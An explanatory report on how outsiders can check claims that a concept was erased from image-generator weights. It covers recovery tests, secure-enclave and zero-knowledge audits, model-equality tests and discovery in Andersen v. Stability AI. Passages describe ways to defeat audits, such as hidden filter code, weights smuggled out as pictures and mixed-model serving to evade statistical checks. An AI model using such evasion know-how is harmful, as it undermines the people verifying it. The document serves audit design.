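SAE-Audit requires both the original model and the edited one. Auditors need the original to identify usable prompts, train the autoencoders, measure which features weakened and supply the values to add. A company that wants outsiders to run the audit therefore has to keep the weights from just before and just after the removal. If it trained the model on other things in between, the comparison will mix the effects of that training with those of the removal.

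A company that filtered its training data will have no before-and-after pair of weights, and one that removed the concept years ago may have deleted the old weights. A company that kept both sets would have to protect both, though secure enclaves could make this easier. For illegal content, the tester would also need legal permission, because the audit makes the original model generate images of the concept repeatedly.

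The pair must also be genuine. If a company supplied an unrelated model as the "original", the added features would be meaningless and the audit would find nothing. A tester can guard against this by subtracting one set of weights from the other. Two unrelated models would differ almost everywhere. When Shi and colleagues subtracted the weights of their edited models, they found, for example, that MACE had changed exactly 32 arrays of numbers in the denoising model and nothing in the text encoder. The same subtraction is also the test that takes the least effort in this field. If a company says it edited the weights and the two files are identical, the statement is false.

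Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Each combination took about an hour and a half on four Nvidia A100 graphics processors, which are now several generations old.

### Training the edited model further

The other test needs only the edited model, although comparing it with the original makes the results easier to interpret. The tester trains the edited model on new pictures and checks whether ordinary prompts then produce the concept again.

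Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found that an erased concept can return even when the model is then trained on pictures that do not show it, which they called "concept resurgence". For example, they erased 100 celebrities and then trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. The table gives the share of images that showed the erased concept in Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after the extra training.

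| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Iron Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 0% → 10.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% | 0% → 10.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 0% → 36.7% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 0% → 13.3% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 0% → 10.0% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 10.0% → 26.7% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 0% → 0% |

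The results for celebrities and objects are dramatic for most methods. The Iron Man results are less certain because every percentage is a multiple of one thirtieth, so each probably comes from about 30 images. Some methods, such as SalUn on objects, had barely worked in the first place.

This happens because different concepts share weights. Suppose the model needs a weight to be near 3 to draw any small ball, and an edit that erases golf balls moves it to 1. Training on tennis balls moves the weight back towards 3, and the model draws golf balls again even though none appeared in the training pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues proved that, in a simplified, linear diffusion model, some resurgence is inevitable if the new training changes the weights in any direction that overlaps with the erased concept's.

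This makes resurgence better evidence of stored knowledge than recovery by adding features. If a model can draw a specific person again after training on pictures of other people, those pictures cannot have supplied that person's face. The argument is weaker for simple objects, since pictures of tennis balls teach a model a good deal about golf balls.

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ran a similar test in ten stages, moving from pictures of closely related things to more distant ones. After ESD-u had removed them, golf balls returned within 50 pictures and Van Gogh's style returned later. The style did not return at all after removal with ESD-x, UCE or Receler. The paper cites George and colleagues, who had found that erased content returned with every method they examined, so the result evidently depends on the details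 of the test.

How well an erasure survives further training depends above all on the training pictures. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) trained erased models on pictures that the original model had made in Van Gogh's style. After 100 training steps with one picture each, erasure scores for ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune had fallen to between 1.5 and 18.5 per cent, where 100 would mean that the detector never found the style. The score for the paper's own method, CeFlune, fell from 99 per cent to zero, while AdvUnlearn's fell only from 92 to 72.5.

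The model edited with UCE therefore did not regain Van Gogh's style after further training on pictures of other things, but regained it quickly after training on pictures in his style. This quick recovery is weak evidence that UCE had left his style in the weights, because nobody measured how fast a model that had never seen Van Gogh would learn the style from the same pictures.

UCE's results also show why one kind of test is not enough. It resisted further training on other concepts better than any other method in the 2024 study, but it had the most recoveries in SAE-Audit (9 of 13) and ranked last of seven methods against learned embeddings in the tests by Lu and colleagues. Training on other subjects may do little to reverse UCE's change to how the prompt influences the picture, even if everything needed to draw the concept is still in the other layers.

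A company can also prepare for the test by making its edited model harder to retrain. Aladawi and colleagues describe a hardening step that does this in about six minutes. After hardening, the classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in at most 28.6 per cent of images from the model edited with ESD-u, just under the 30 per cent cutoff for a return. Hardening also delayed the return of golf balls from the first stage to the fourth. They describe the step as a defence, not a way of removing concepts, so a hardened model that passes this test may still contain the concept.

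### How much a failed recovery proves

*Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) concludes that existing methods "do not remove information from diffusion models", because its tests could always bring the erased concepts back. Recovery alone can't fully support this conclusion, since the search may have supplied part of the image, and Shi and colleagues leave the question open. Still, one reliable recovery is enough to refute a claim that a concept was removed from the weights.

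Confirming the claim is much harder. Random sampling can put an upper bound on the failure rate for an agreed pool of text prompts, but there is no comparable pool of changes to a model's activations or of training sets, so a tester tries only a tiny, hand-picked selection. A hundred failed attempts do not show that the next one has less than a 3 per cent chance of success, because the next tester may use a better method. Without the learned-embedding test, the SAE-Audit results for Van Gogh would have looked reassuring.

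A tester can report only that the concept did not return under particular tests with particular budgets. That is still useful, especially if the same tests succeed on a control. The tester could ask the company for a second copy of the model with a different concept erased by a method known to be weak, such as ESD-x, and run every test on both copies. If the tests recover the weakly erased concept but not the disputed one, that supports the company's claim.

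Companies could also make claims that testers can check, unlike "the concept is gone from the weights", which sets no limits. For example, a company could claim that golf balls appear in fewer than 1 per cent of images after 1,000 steps of training on any pictures that do not show golf balls. That claim is still broad, but a tester can check it on a sample of such training sets.

### From Stable Diffusion to closed models

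Nearly all this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is small and old by current standards. Suriyakumar and colleagues also used version 2.1, a close relative. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) reports that training can reactivate erased concepts in publicly available models, and describes its method as working across architectures. This makes it less likely that the problem is limited to Stable Diffusion.

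There is very little evidence that SAE-Audit works on other models. Shi and colleagues tried it on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer open model with a different architecture, using one breed of dog and one erasure method. The detector found the dog in 11 of 48 images with the chosen features and 8 of 48 with random ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. The average detector score rose slightly more with the chosen features. With no intervention, the edited model drew the dog in 6 of 48 images and the original in only 26, so the range in which an effect could show was narrow.

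The general reasons for expecting incomplete removal should apply to closed models too, because larger models also share weights between concepts and companies want edits that do little damage to other pictures. The recovery rates may differ, because no one outside the companies knows which erasure methods they use, if any. A system that works very differently from a diffusion model would need different tools. The further-training test could also be harder to interpret on a larger model. A more capable model may learn an unfamiliar object from a few pictures, so relearning an erased object quickly would be weaker evidence that the model had never lost it.

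Customers of a closed generator cannot change its activations, and most cannot retrain it, so a company might argue that these failures are harmless while its weights stay secret. This defence is reasonable against SAE-Audit but less so against concept resurgence, because the company itself may retrain the model for each new version. If it removes a character in one version and then trains the next on millions of new pictures, the character could return in response to ordinary prompts without anyone intending it. The company would need to repeat its checks for each release. An outsider would need only a raw endpoint to catch this kind of failure.

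## Secure enclaves: inspecting weights without handing them over

Searching for embeddings, changing activations and training a model further all require its weights or gradients, and few companies will give them to outsiders. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside evaluator who has received unencrypted frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret. Companies have invested heavily in their weights, and anyone who copied an image model could run it without its filters.

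The auditor also needs to keep its prompts and reference pictures secret, because a company that sees them could train the next version to pass those particular tests. Contracts usually require the company to promise not to log anything. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write on behalf of Google DeepMind that such agreements have long kept outside prompts confidential. But an auditor has no good way to check that a company kept its promise.

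A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The company could load its weights into the enclave and the auditor could load its tests, without either seeing what the other loaded. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, this can give the auditor de facto white-box access.

### How an enclave audit works

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.

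The following steps combine the procedure of Trask and colleagues with that of Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*.

1. The company publishes a hash of its weights. The hash changes completely if a single weight does, and it does not reveal the weights.
2. The company supplies a mock model, which accepts the same inputs as the real one but has made-up contents. The auditor uses it to write and debug the tests.
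3. Both sides review the code that will run, and approve it.
4. One side starts the enclave. The system hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the hardware signs the list of hashes. This signed list is the attestation, and both sides compare it with the software they expected.
5. Each side encrypts its files so that only this enclave can open them, and uploads them. The enclave hashes the weights it receives, which shows whether they match the published hash.
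6. The tests run, the agreed results leave the enclave, and it shuts down.

In the version by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave also signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and publishes it in a public log. The model's hash only becomes public at that point, so a company that claims to have removed a concept should publish the hash when it makes the claim. Otherwise, it could prepare a cleaner model after hearing that an auditor is coming. If the company edited an existing model, it should also publish the original's hash, because some tests compare the two models.

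A software hash is useful only if the auditor knows which software it belongs to. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer would then have to collude to break the guarantees. Researchers have found ways to attack enclave hardware, so both sides have to keep it patched and accept some remaining risk.

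A company may not want to show the auditor all the code that runs its model. Trask and colleagues would let either side black out parts of its code if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This protects the auditor's prompts but is not enough to test a removal claim, because a filter can be built entirely from approved operations such as ordinary arithmetic. A few hidden lines could detect embeddings close to "Van Gogh" and replace them, so the auditor would be testing a filter without knowing it. For a model-level or weight-level claim, the auditor has to read all the code between the prompt and the image, or run the weights with its own code.

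The company has to be just as careful about the auditor's code, because an image file can carry other data. An uncompressed picture of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 bytes. At two bytes per weight, the denoising model in Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes up about 1.7 billion bytes, so a dishonest auditor could write a test program that copies it out as about 2,200 pictures. Banning network operations would not prevent this, since the pictures are supposed to leave the enclave. The company has to read the code that produces them, and could also require heavy compression.

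Whoever starts the enclave can also switch it off, so a company that starts it could end an audit that was going badly. The auditor should therefore start the enclave, or both sides should record the audit in a public log before the tests begin.

### The pilots so far

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a working prototype. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with eight billion weights, in an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor (GPU). To fit the model into memory, they compressed it to four bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language.

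| Set-up | Knowledge questions correct | Toxic outputs | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | 51.4% | 2.4% | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave, compressed model | 52.6% | 2.0% | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | 58.9% | 2.6% | 202 | $0.12 |

In the prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave itself slowed the model by only about a tenth. The price doubled because the enclave needed a larger machine, and the rest of the extra cost came from doing without a GPU. They report that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, but that ratio matches the set-up without an enclave. The prices in their table show that the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using a GPU. They expect that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

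The compression would be a problem for a removal audit because an erasure edit may alter the weights only slightly, and rounding every weight could weaken the edit or change its effect. The prototype can attest that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave the same way on an erased concept.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, had already tried an enclave with a GPU in 2024, together with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the test, which was deliberately tiny. GPT-2, an open language model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's weights, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The enclave used an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. Agreeing on the computation and running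 it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot protected no real secrets. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first pilot that did. Two outside bodies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed language model that was no longer new. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore.

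The model ran on one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory in Google's cloud. In the MLCommons test, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff judge them. The technical report gives neither the model's size nor any scores, so the pilot is evidence that such an audit can take place, but not of how the model behaved. The report's overhead figure of less than 5 per cent comes from Nvidia, not from measurements in this pilot.

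AVERI also had to take more on trust than the design is meant to require. It agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect some proprietary components of Google's software. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because the build process uses private keys. Google's services both signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the company that runs the computer, but here that company also owned the model under test. This may be acceptable when the aim is to keep prompts out of training data, but for a disputed removal claim, the model's owner should use another company's cloud. The report doesn't describe any public hash of the weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google's customers were using the model that AVERI tested.

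No one seems to have published an audit of an image generator in an enclave. The closest example is MedPerf, an MLCommons platform that tests medical AI models on patient data inside Google's enclaves, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Trask and colleagues (2026) note that the models tested include medical imaging models, but they do not mention text-to-image models. NIST, the American standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, so more pilots are likely.

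The open models that researchers have studied would be small enough to inspect in an enclave. The denoising model in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about a ninth as many weights as the Llama model in the Cambridge prototype. A commercial generator could be too large for one GPU, and Trask and colleagues still listed enclaves that span many GPUs as future work in November 2026.

### Testing for an artist's style

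Suppose a company has published hashes of its weights from before and after an edit that it says erased a living painter's style. The painter's auditor wants to know whether the style is still there. A program that both sides approve in advance could run most of the tests in the research literature.

| Test | Fits a fixed program? | What leaves the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract one set of weights from the other | Yes | A list of the layers that changed |
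| Prompts that name the painter or allude to the work | Yes | Images and detection rates |
| Search for an embedding, using the painter's pictures | Yes | Images made with the embedding |
| Train the edited model further | Yes | Images made after training |
| Strengthen features that the edit weakened (SAE-Audit) | Mostly | Images and detection rates |
| Follow up something unexpected | No | Depends on what the auditor finds |

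The embedding search probably benefits most from an enclave, which can show that the images came from weights matching the published hash and that the approved program ran every step. The auditor then doesn't have to trust the company to run the search properly, and the program can delete the learned embedding at the end.

Some tests need adapting because a program in an enclave cannot call outside services. EraseEval, for instance, uses GPT-4o to caption the images. The auditor could load an open captioning model into the enclave, or take the images out and caption them afterwards. The auditor should look at the images either way, since detectors make mistakes about style, as they did with the dotted "Seurats" in the SAE-Audit experiments.

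SAE-Audit is harder to specify in advance. A program can select features by rule, but Shi and colleagues looked at their results while working out the rules. An auditor could work out the rules on an open model first, though the settings may not suit the company's model. Computing time is a smaller problem, since an audit would take about six hours on a single GPU like the four they used, if the job fits in its memory.

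Secure enclaves are poorly suited to open-ended exploration because each new program needs another review. If an investigator notices that the model can still produce the artist's skies but not the portraits, the approved program will not include a test to find out why. Reaching agreement took almost half an hour even with five rows of data and a public model, and a company's lawyers and security staff could take much longer over a closed model's weights.

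The company could instead approve a set of operations once. The auditor might be allowed to enter any prompt, strengthen any feature up to a limit, or train on any pictures for up to 1,000 steps, and to combine these in any order. The enclave would release only images, up to an agreed number. The auditor could then explore a good deal without a new review each time. Anything more open would resemble the supervised source code inspections done in lawsuits.

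### Checking that users get the audited model

An enclave audit applies only to a file with a particular hash, and the company could serve a different file to its users. It might do so to deceive people or because it has released a new version.

Schnabl and colleagues would solve this by running the live service in enclaves too. When the service starts, the enclave fetches the audit's records from the public log, hashes the weights it received, and stops if the hash does not match the records. Every answer comes with a signed statement that links the prompt, the answer, the model's hash and the audit result. For an image generator, the signed statement would also help a tester who gets the product to imitate the painter, because the company could not deny that the audited model made the picture.

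This guarantee covers only the answers that carry a signed statement. A company could send people who ask for statements to the audited model and everyone else to another one, unless users' software checks every answer automatically. Updates are also difficult, because any change to the weights, however trivial, produces a new hash, and the hash doesn't show whether the concept has come back. The company would need a new audit for each release, and releases can be only weeks apart.

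If the company will not run its service in enclaves, outsiders can test statistically whether two endpoints run the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to both and compare how similar the answers are within each endpoint and between the two:

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

$p$ and $p'$ are two answers from the first endpoint, $q$ and $q'$ are two from the second, and $k$ measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If answers from the same endpoint have an average similarity of 0.80 and answers from different endpoints 0.75, the MMD is 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.10. If both endpoints run the same model, it should be close to zero. The tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the MMD each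 time to see how large a value chance alone would produce.

Gao and colleagues tried this on language models they had compressed or watermarked. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting the change, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's released weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

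A removal audit would compare images from the product with a reference sample of images from the enclave. The comparison would have to use prompts that the product's filters ignore, or the filters alone would make the two sets differ. But a good erasure edit leaves images from unrelated prompts almost unchanged, so the test is weakest against the most important substitution, in which the company goes on serving the original, unedited model. One result from Gao and colleagues is mildly encouraging. They trained a language model briefly on computer code, and their test detected the change more than half the time using prompts from Wikipedia. Whether it would work as well for an edit to an image model's cross-attention layers is an open question.

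A company could try to evade the test by mixing the two models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that substituting a different model at random for some requests greatly weakens such tests. The effect is large because MMD is a squared distance. If the product uses the unedited model for only a tenth of requests, the distance between the average answers falls to a tenth, and MMD falls to a hundredth, from 0.10 to 0.001 in the example. The paper concludes that no software method can reliably catch a determined provider, and that enclaves are the strongest protection.

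*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) cautions that passing the test does not certify that a service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. The paper applied the test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and found several whose answers differed from the official ones.

Other researchers have developed checks for image generators. *VerifyPrompt* (2024) searches for an unusual prompt that makes one model draw a specific picture while other models draw something entirely different. Guo and Dong (2026), in *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, also address resellers, such as a platform that advertises DALL-E 3 but secretly runs Stable Diffusion 1.4. Those two models are very different, but an edited model may be nearly identical to its original. Guo and Dong describe an earlier method in which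 users get the test prompt from the model's official owner, which wouldn't help when the owner is the company under suspicion. An auditor could search for such a prompt inside the enclave and keep it secret, but it probably wouldn't work on a product that rewrites prompts.

Controlling the random seed would help much more than any of these tests. If users could set the seed and turn off prompt rewriting, an auditor could request the same picture from the product and from the enclave and compare the two directly. Even one clear mismatch would need an explanation.

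### Zero-knowledge proofs

Enclaves require both sides to trust a chip manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines it as a way for one party to prove a statement to another without revealing anything except that it is true. For example, a company could prove that weights with a published hash get a certain score on a given test while keeping the weights secret.

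*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended this to training. In its system, ZkAudit, the company publishes cryptographic commitments to its dataset and weights, which work much like the hashes in an enclave audit. The company then proves that the weights came from training on that dataset. Outsiders can ask questions about the hidden data, such as whether the company used particular copyrighted works, and get answers with proofs. The system does reveal the model's architecture.

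Searching the training data inside an enclave could help check the company's claim that it kept something out of that data, which tests on the finished weights cannot settle. The painter could learn that none of the pictures on a given list were in the dataset. The model might still be able to imitate the painter's style, because the dataset might contain copies that the search missed or work by the painter's imitators. An enclave could in principle also attest to a training run, but only if the company had trained the model inside it from the start.

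ZkAudit works for simple recommendation systems and image classifiers, which are much smaller than a modern image generator. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, reports that researchers are still trying to make proofs of training practical beyond toy examples. Proofs about a finished model are easier but still slow. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system as "orders of magnitude slower" than their enclave approach. An embedding search runs the model a thousand times or more and calculates a gradient each time, so proving that a company ran one correctly would take an extremely large amount of computation.

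The company also runs the computation itself, so it sees the auditor's tests. This matters less if the company has to publish its commitment first, because it can't then change the weights to suit the tests. The auditor would still need new tests for the next version.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) compares enclaves with zero-knowledge proofs. It recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where the parties trust only cryptography and want evidence that others can check again later, and enclaves where the parties are willing to trust the hardware. For removal claims, the searches most likely to find a concept also take the most computation to prove, so they are better run in an enclave. A zero-knowledge proof could be practical for much simpler checks, such as showing that two committed sets of weights differ in the layers the company says it edited.

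## Andersen v. Stability AI: what discovery reached

Raw endpoints, gradient access and enclave audits all depend on the company's cooperation. During discovery in a US lawsuit, however, each side must hand over the relevant evidence it holds or open it for inspection, and a judge can compel a company that refuses. The longest-running such case involving image generators is Andersen v. Stability AI, which a group of artists filed in federal court in the Northern District of California in January 2023.

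The artists allege that the companies copied their work, not that anyone falsely claimed to have removed it. But the case has produced several rulings on how much of an image generator outsiders may inspect, and these rulings would probably influence a dispute about removal.

### The claims, and the theory that the model is a copy

Eight artists, including Sarah Andersen and Karla Ortiz, are suing Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and Midjourney on behalf of a proposed class that they believe has millions of members. The artists can test Stable Diffusion themselves because its weights are public, but Midjourney's generator is closed.

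In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the original complaint but let the artists amend it. According to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, he wanted plausible facts to support their theory that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of its training images. In August 2024 he allowed claims of direct and induced copyright infringement to go ahead, and the case moved to discovery. The induced infringement claim is that Stability facilitated copying by distributing Stable Diffusion to other AI companies, according to JIPEL, a New York University law journal.

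According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the case now proceeds on copyright claims against all four companies and on claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act (the federal trademark law). The Lanham Act claims concern a list of artists whose styles Midjourney's models could allegedly emulate. The artists say that publishing the list implied their endorsement, and that Midjourney profited from imitations of their styles.

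The theory that the model contains copies of its training images can't be true of every image. LAION-5B, the public dataset at the centre of the case, lists the web addresses of 5.85 billion images. The denoising model in Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes up about 1.7 billion bytes, or about 0.3 bytes per image if it had trained on the whole list. It could still have memorised some images.

If a court accepted the theory for a particular painting, a filter would no longer count as removal, because the copy would still be in the weights. The artists also want the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of all infringing copies, which they could argue includes the models. A company that wanted to edit its model instead of destroying it would then have to persuade a judge that the edit had worked. Nobody seems to have proposed this publicly, but it is the most likely way for a weight-level claim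 to come up in this case.

### How discovery works

Federal rules let each side obtain any evidence that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportional to the needs of the case, and not legally privileged. The parties can request documents, send written questions called interrogatories, and question witnesses under oath in depositions. Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros handles the discovery disputes in Andersen.

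A protective order limits who may see confidential evidence and what they may do with it. In this case, the most sensitive material carries the label "Attorneys' Eyes Only" or "Highly Confidential – Source Code". The artists' lawyers can see it. If a company objects to an outside expert seeing it, the judge has to weigh the risk of harm from disclosure against the artists' need. Companies usually provide source code on a secured computer with no internet connection, where approved reviewers can read the code but print only limited parts.

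In March 2025, Judge Cisneros of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California settled many of the rules for discovery in her *Order on ESI Protocol; Protective Order; Deposition Protocol* (ESI is electronically stored information). She mostly chose a figure between the two sides' proposals.

| Issue | Artists proposed | Companies proposed | Judge ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose files each party has to search | 24 | 5 | 12 |
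| Search terms per person | No limit | 5 | 15 |
| Depositions of the companies' witnesses | 60 | 12 | 30 |

The rules cover messages on services such as Slack, Microsoft Teams and Telegram as well as formal documents. The judge also adopted the companies' broad definition of source code, which includes programmers' comments, revision histories and engineering specifications. This definition determines which records get the strictest protection, not which records a company must produce. It therefore restricts who can read the records most likely to explain how a company removed a concept, such as an engineer's note on why a filter was added.

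### What the companies had produced by January 2026

The parties described their progress in a *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), which they filed on 13 January.

| Company | Pages of documents | Training data | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 79,257 | Provided on hard drives and through Google Cloud | Open to inspection for the models currently at issue |
| Runway | 167,486 | More than 60 terabytes of LAION-5B on hard drives | Open to inspection for the models currently at issue |
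| Stability AI | 20,282 | About 100 terabytes through Amazon's cloud | Not mentioned |
| DeviantArt | 6,145 | Has no relevant LAION data | Not mentioned |

The four companies had produced 273,170 pages in total, and the eight artists had produced 180,368. Both sides must comply with discovery, so an artist who sues to find out what a company did has to give that company's lawyers access to personal and business files and answer their questions under oath.

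Stability's 100 terabytes of data were hard to use because they came as more than 260,000 objects, or stored files, with no manifest to explain them. The average object is nearly 400 megabytes, so many probably contain large numbers of pictures. The artists wanted the "roadmap" that Stability uses to navigate the data, and documents showing which files belonged to which models, datasets or training runs. They argued that their existing requests covered this. Stability replied that it had met its obligations by producing the data as it keeps it in the ordinary course of business, and that the artists would have to make new requests for anything more.

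The missing explanation would matter in a dispute over removal. Suppose a company says that it excluded a painter's work from version 7 of its model, and the painter finds a file of it among 100 terabytes of files. The company could have used that file only for version 5, or downloaded it and filtered it out before training. Without records that link files to training runs, the painter has evidence that the company held a copy, but not that version 7 was trained on it.

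### Whether anyone asked for the weights

There is no clear public evidence that the artists have requested, received or tested the weights of a closed model, or used a running copy of one in discovery. The joint statement mentions neither weights nor a running copy. It lists the most recent written requests by number without describing them, so one could be for weights, and sealed filings could contain more information.

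Midjourney agreed to let the artists inspect its source code, but that is not enough to verify that a concept has been removed. The code contains the instructions for training and running a model, but not the weights. With the code alone, an expert could learn how Midjourney builds its models and perhaps how its filters work, but could not generate images or run any of the tests described in earlier sections.

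The March 2025 order comes closest to addressing weights in a paragraph on "Model Data". The artists had suggested example formats in which the companies might produce it. Judge Cisneros kept the paragraph but ruled that the examples did not require anyone to use those formats, and the final wording says only that the parties will discuss how "Model Data, if any, should be produced". "Model Data" could cover weights, but it could also mean training logs or settings.

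Model weights can be subject to discovery. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) reports that the court in Disney's suit against Midjourney ordered the studios to produce documents about certain of their own image and video generators, "including training datasets, datasources, or model weights". The artists in Andersen would have a good argument that Midjourney's weights are relevant too, because searching a model is one way to find out whether it contains copies of their pictures. Midjourney would probably object that the weights are its most valuable trade secret. A judge could address that objection by ordering a test in a secure enclave.

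### Midjourney's other training data

The artists allege that Midjourney trained its models on the LAION datasets and on data from "private data partners". They requested all of this data, but Midjourney offered only the LAION datasets. Judge Cisneros sided with Midjourney on 27 June 2025 in the *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025).

The artists argued that copying a registered artwork is infringement whether the copy came from LAION or elsewhere. Midjourney answered that the other datasets were irrelevant to the claims and that producing them would be too burdensome. The judge agreed that they were irrelevant, because the complaint accused Midjourney only of copying works in the LAION datasets, and the artists could not use discovery to look for claims they had not made.

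The artists also expected Midjourney to argue that any copying was fair use, the exception in US copyright law for some unlicensed copying, because their works were such a tiny fraction of its training data. They said they needed the whole collection to rebut this. The judge replied that the relevant factor compares the amount copied with the artist's original work, not with the size of the training set. If the artists needed to know how large the other datasets were, they could ask in an interrogatory.

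For the Lanham Act claim about style, the artists wanted to compare their works with everything Midjourney had trained on. The judge held that the comparison should be with Midjourney's outputs, and did not see how training data would help.

Magistrate Judge Cisneros left the artists able to ask again only if they could explain concretely how the content of the other datasets would help them answer a fair use defence. A different fair use argument succeeded in March 2026, when she ordered Stability to answer an interrogatory about its enterprise customers. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Cisneros grants Sarah Andersen's discovery request* (2026), she accepted that the answer was relevant to fair use, which depends partly on how commercial the use is.

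The June 2025 ruling is reasonable given the complaint, but it shows how little partial access helps someone confirm that data was excluded. An artist who finds a picture in the LAION files that Midjourney used would seriously undermine a claim that it never trained on that picture, but failing to find it there wouldn't confirm the claim, because Midjourney may have received the same picture from a private partner.

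The reasoning might also help someone who sued over removal directly. If a painter sued a company for advertising that it had purged the painter's work from all its training data, the complaint would put the whole dataset at issue. The burden of producing the data would still be an obstacle, but the company could hardly argue that most of it was irrelevant.

### The artists' expert and the question of "functional competition"

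The artists chose Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, as an expert. He leads the project that developed Glaze, which subtly alters digital artworks so that AI models cannot accurately imitate the artist's style. His team also made Nightshade, which alters pictures so that a model trained on enough of them makes mistakes, such as drawing a leather purse when asked for a cow.

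The companies said that these tools "sabotage" the training of image generators, and that Zhao could use their source code and training data to harm their products more effectively. The artists replied that he was an academic funded by grants and did not compete with the companies for customers. They added that the material would not help his research, because he could not tell from it whether the companies had detected Nightshade images or developed countermeasures. They also said there were few suitable experts who did not work for the companies' competitors.

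While the dispute was pending, Zhao co-wrote a paper on a new tool, Hemlock. Stability cited this when it opposed the artists' later appeal, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Stability AI defendants oppose Andersen's attempt to reverse ruling* (2025).

On 14 July 2025 Judge Cisneros barred the artists from showing Zhao anything with either of the two strictest labels. In the *Order Granting Defendants' Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (2025), she found that his work was "in functional competition" with the companies because he builds tools that attack their models. She believed his statement that Glaze and Nightshade were essentially finished, but he had not agreed to stop developing similar tools during the lawsuit. She did not suggest that he would misuse anything deliberately, but thought he might draw on what he had learned without meaning to.

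Given that risk, the artists had to show that Zhao had unique knowledge. The judge accepted that there were few suitable experts, but not that he was the only one. She pointed to Emily Wenger, a former student of his who had become an expert in a similar case against Google.

Judge Orrick upheld the decision on 29 August. He acknowledged in the *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (2025) that none of the earlier cases dealt with an academic whose tools could disrupt a company's products, but he found no clear error. Zhao can still testify for the artists, but he cannot see the highly confidential evidence, which includes the source code.

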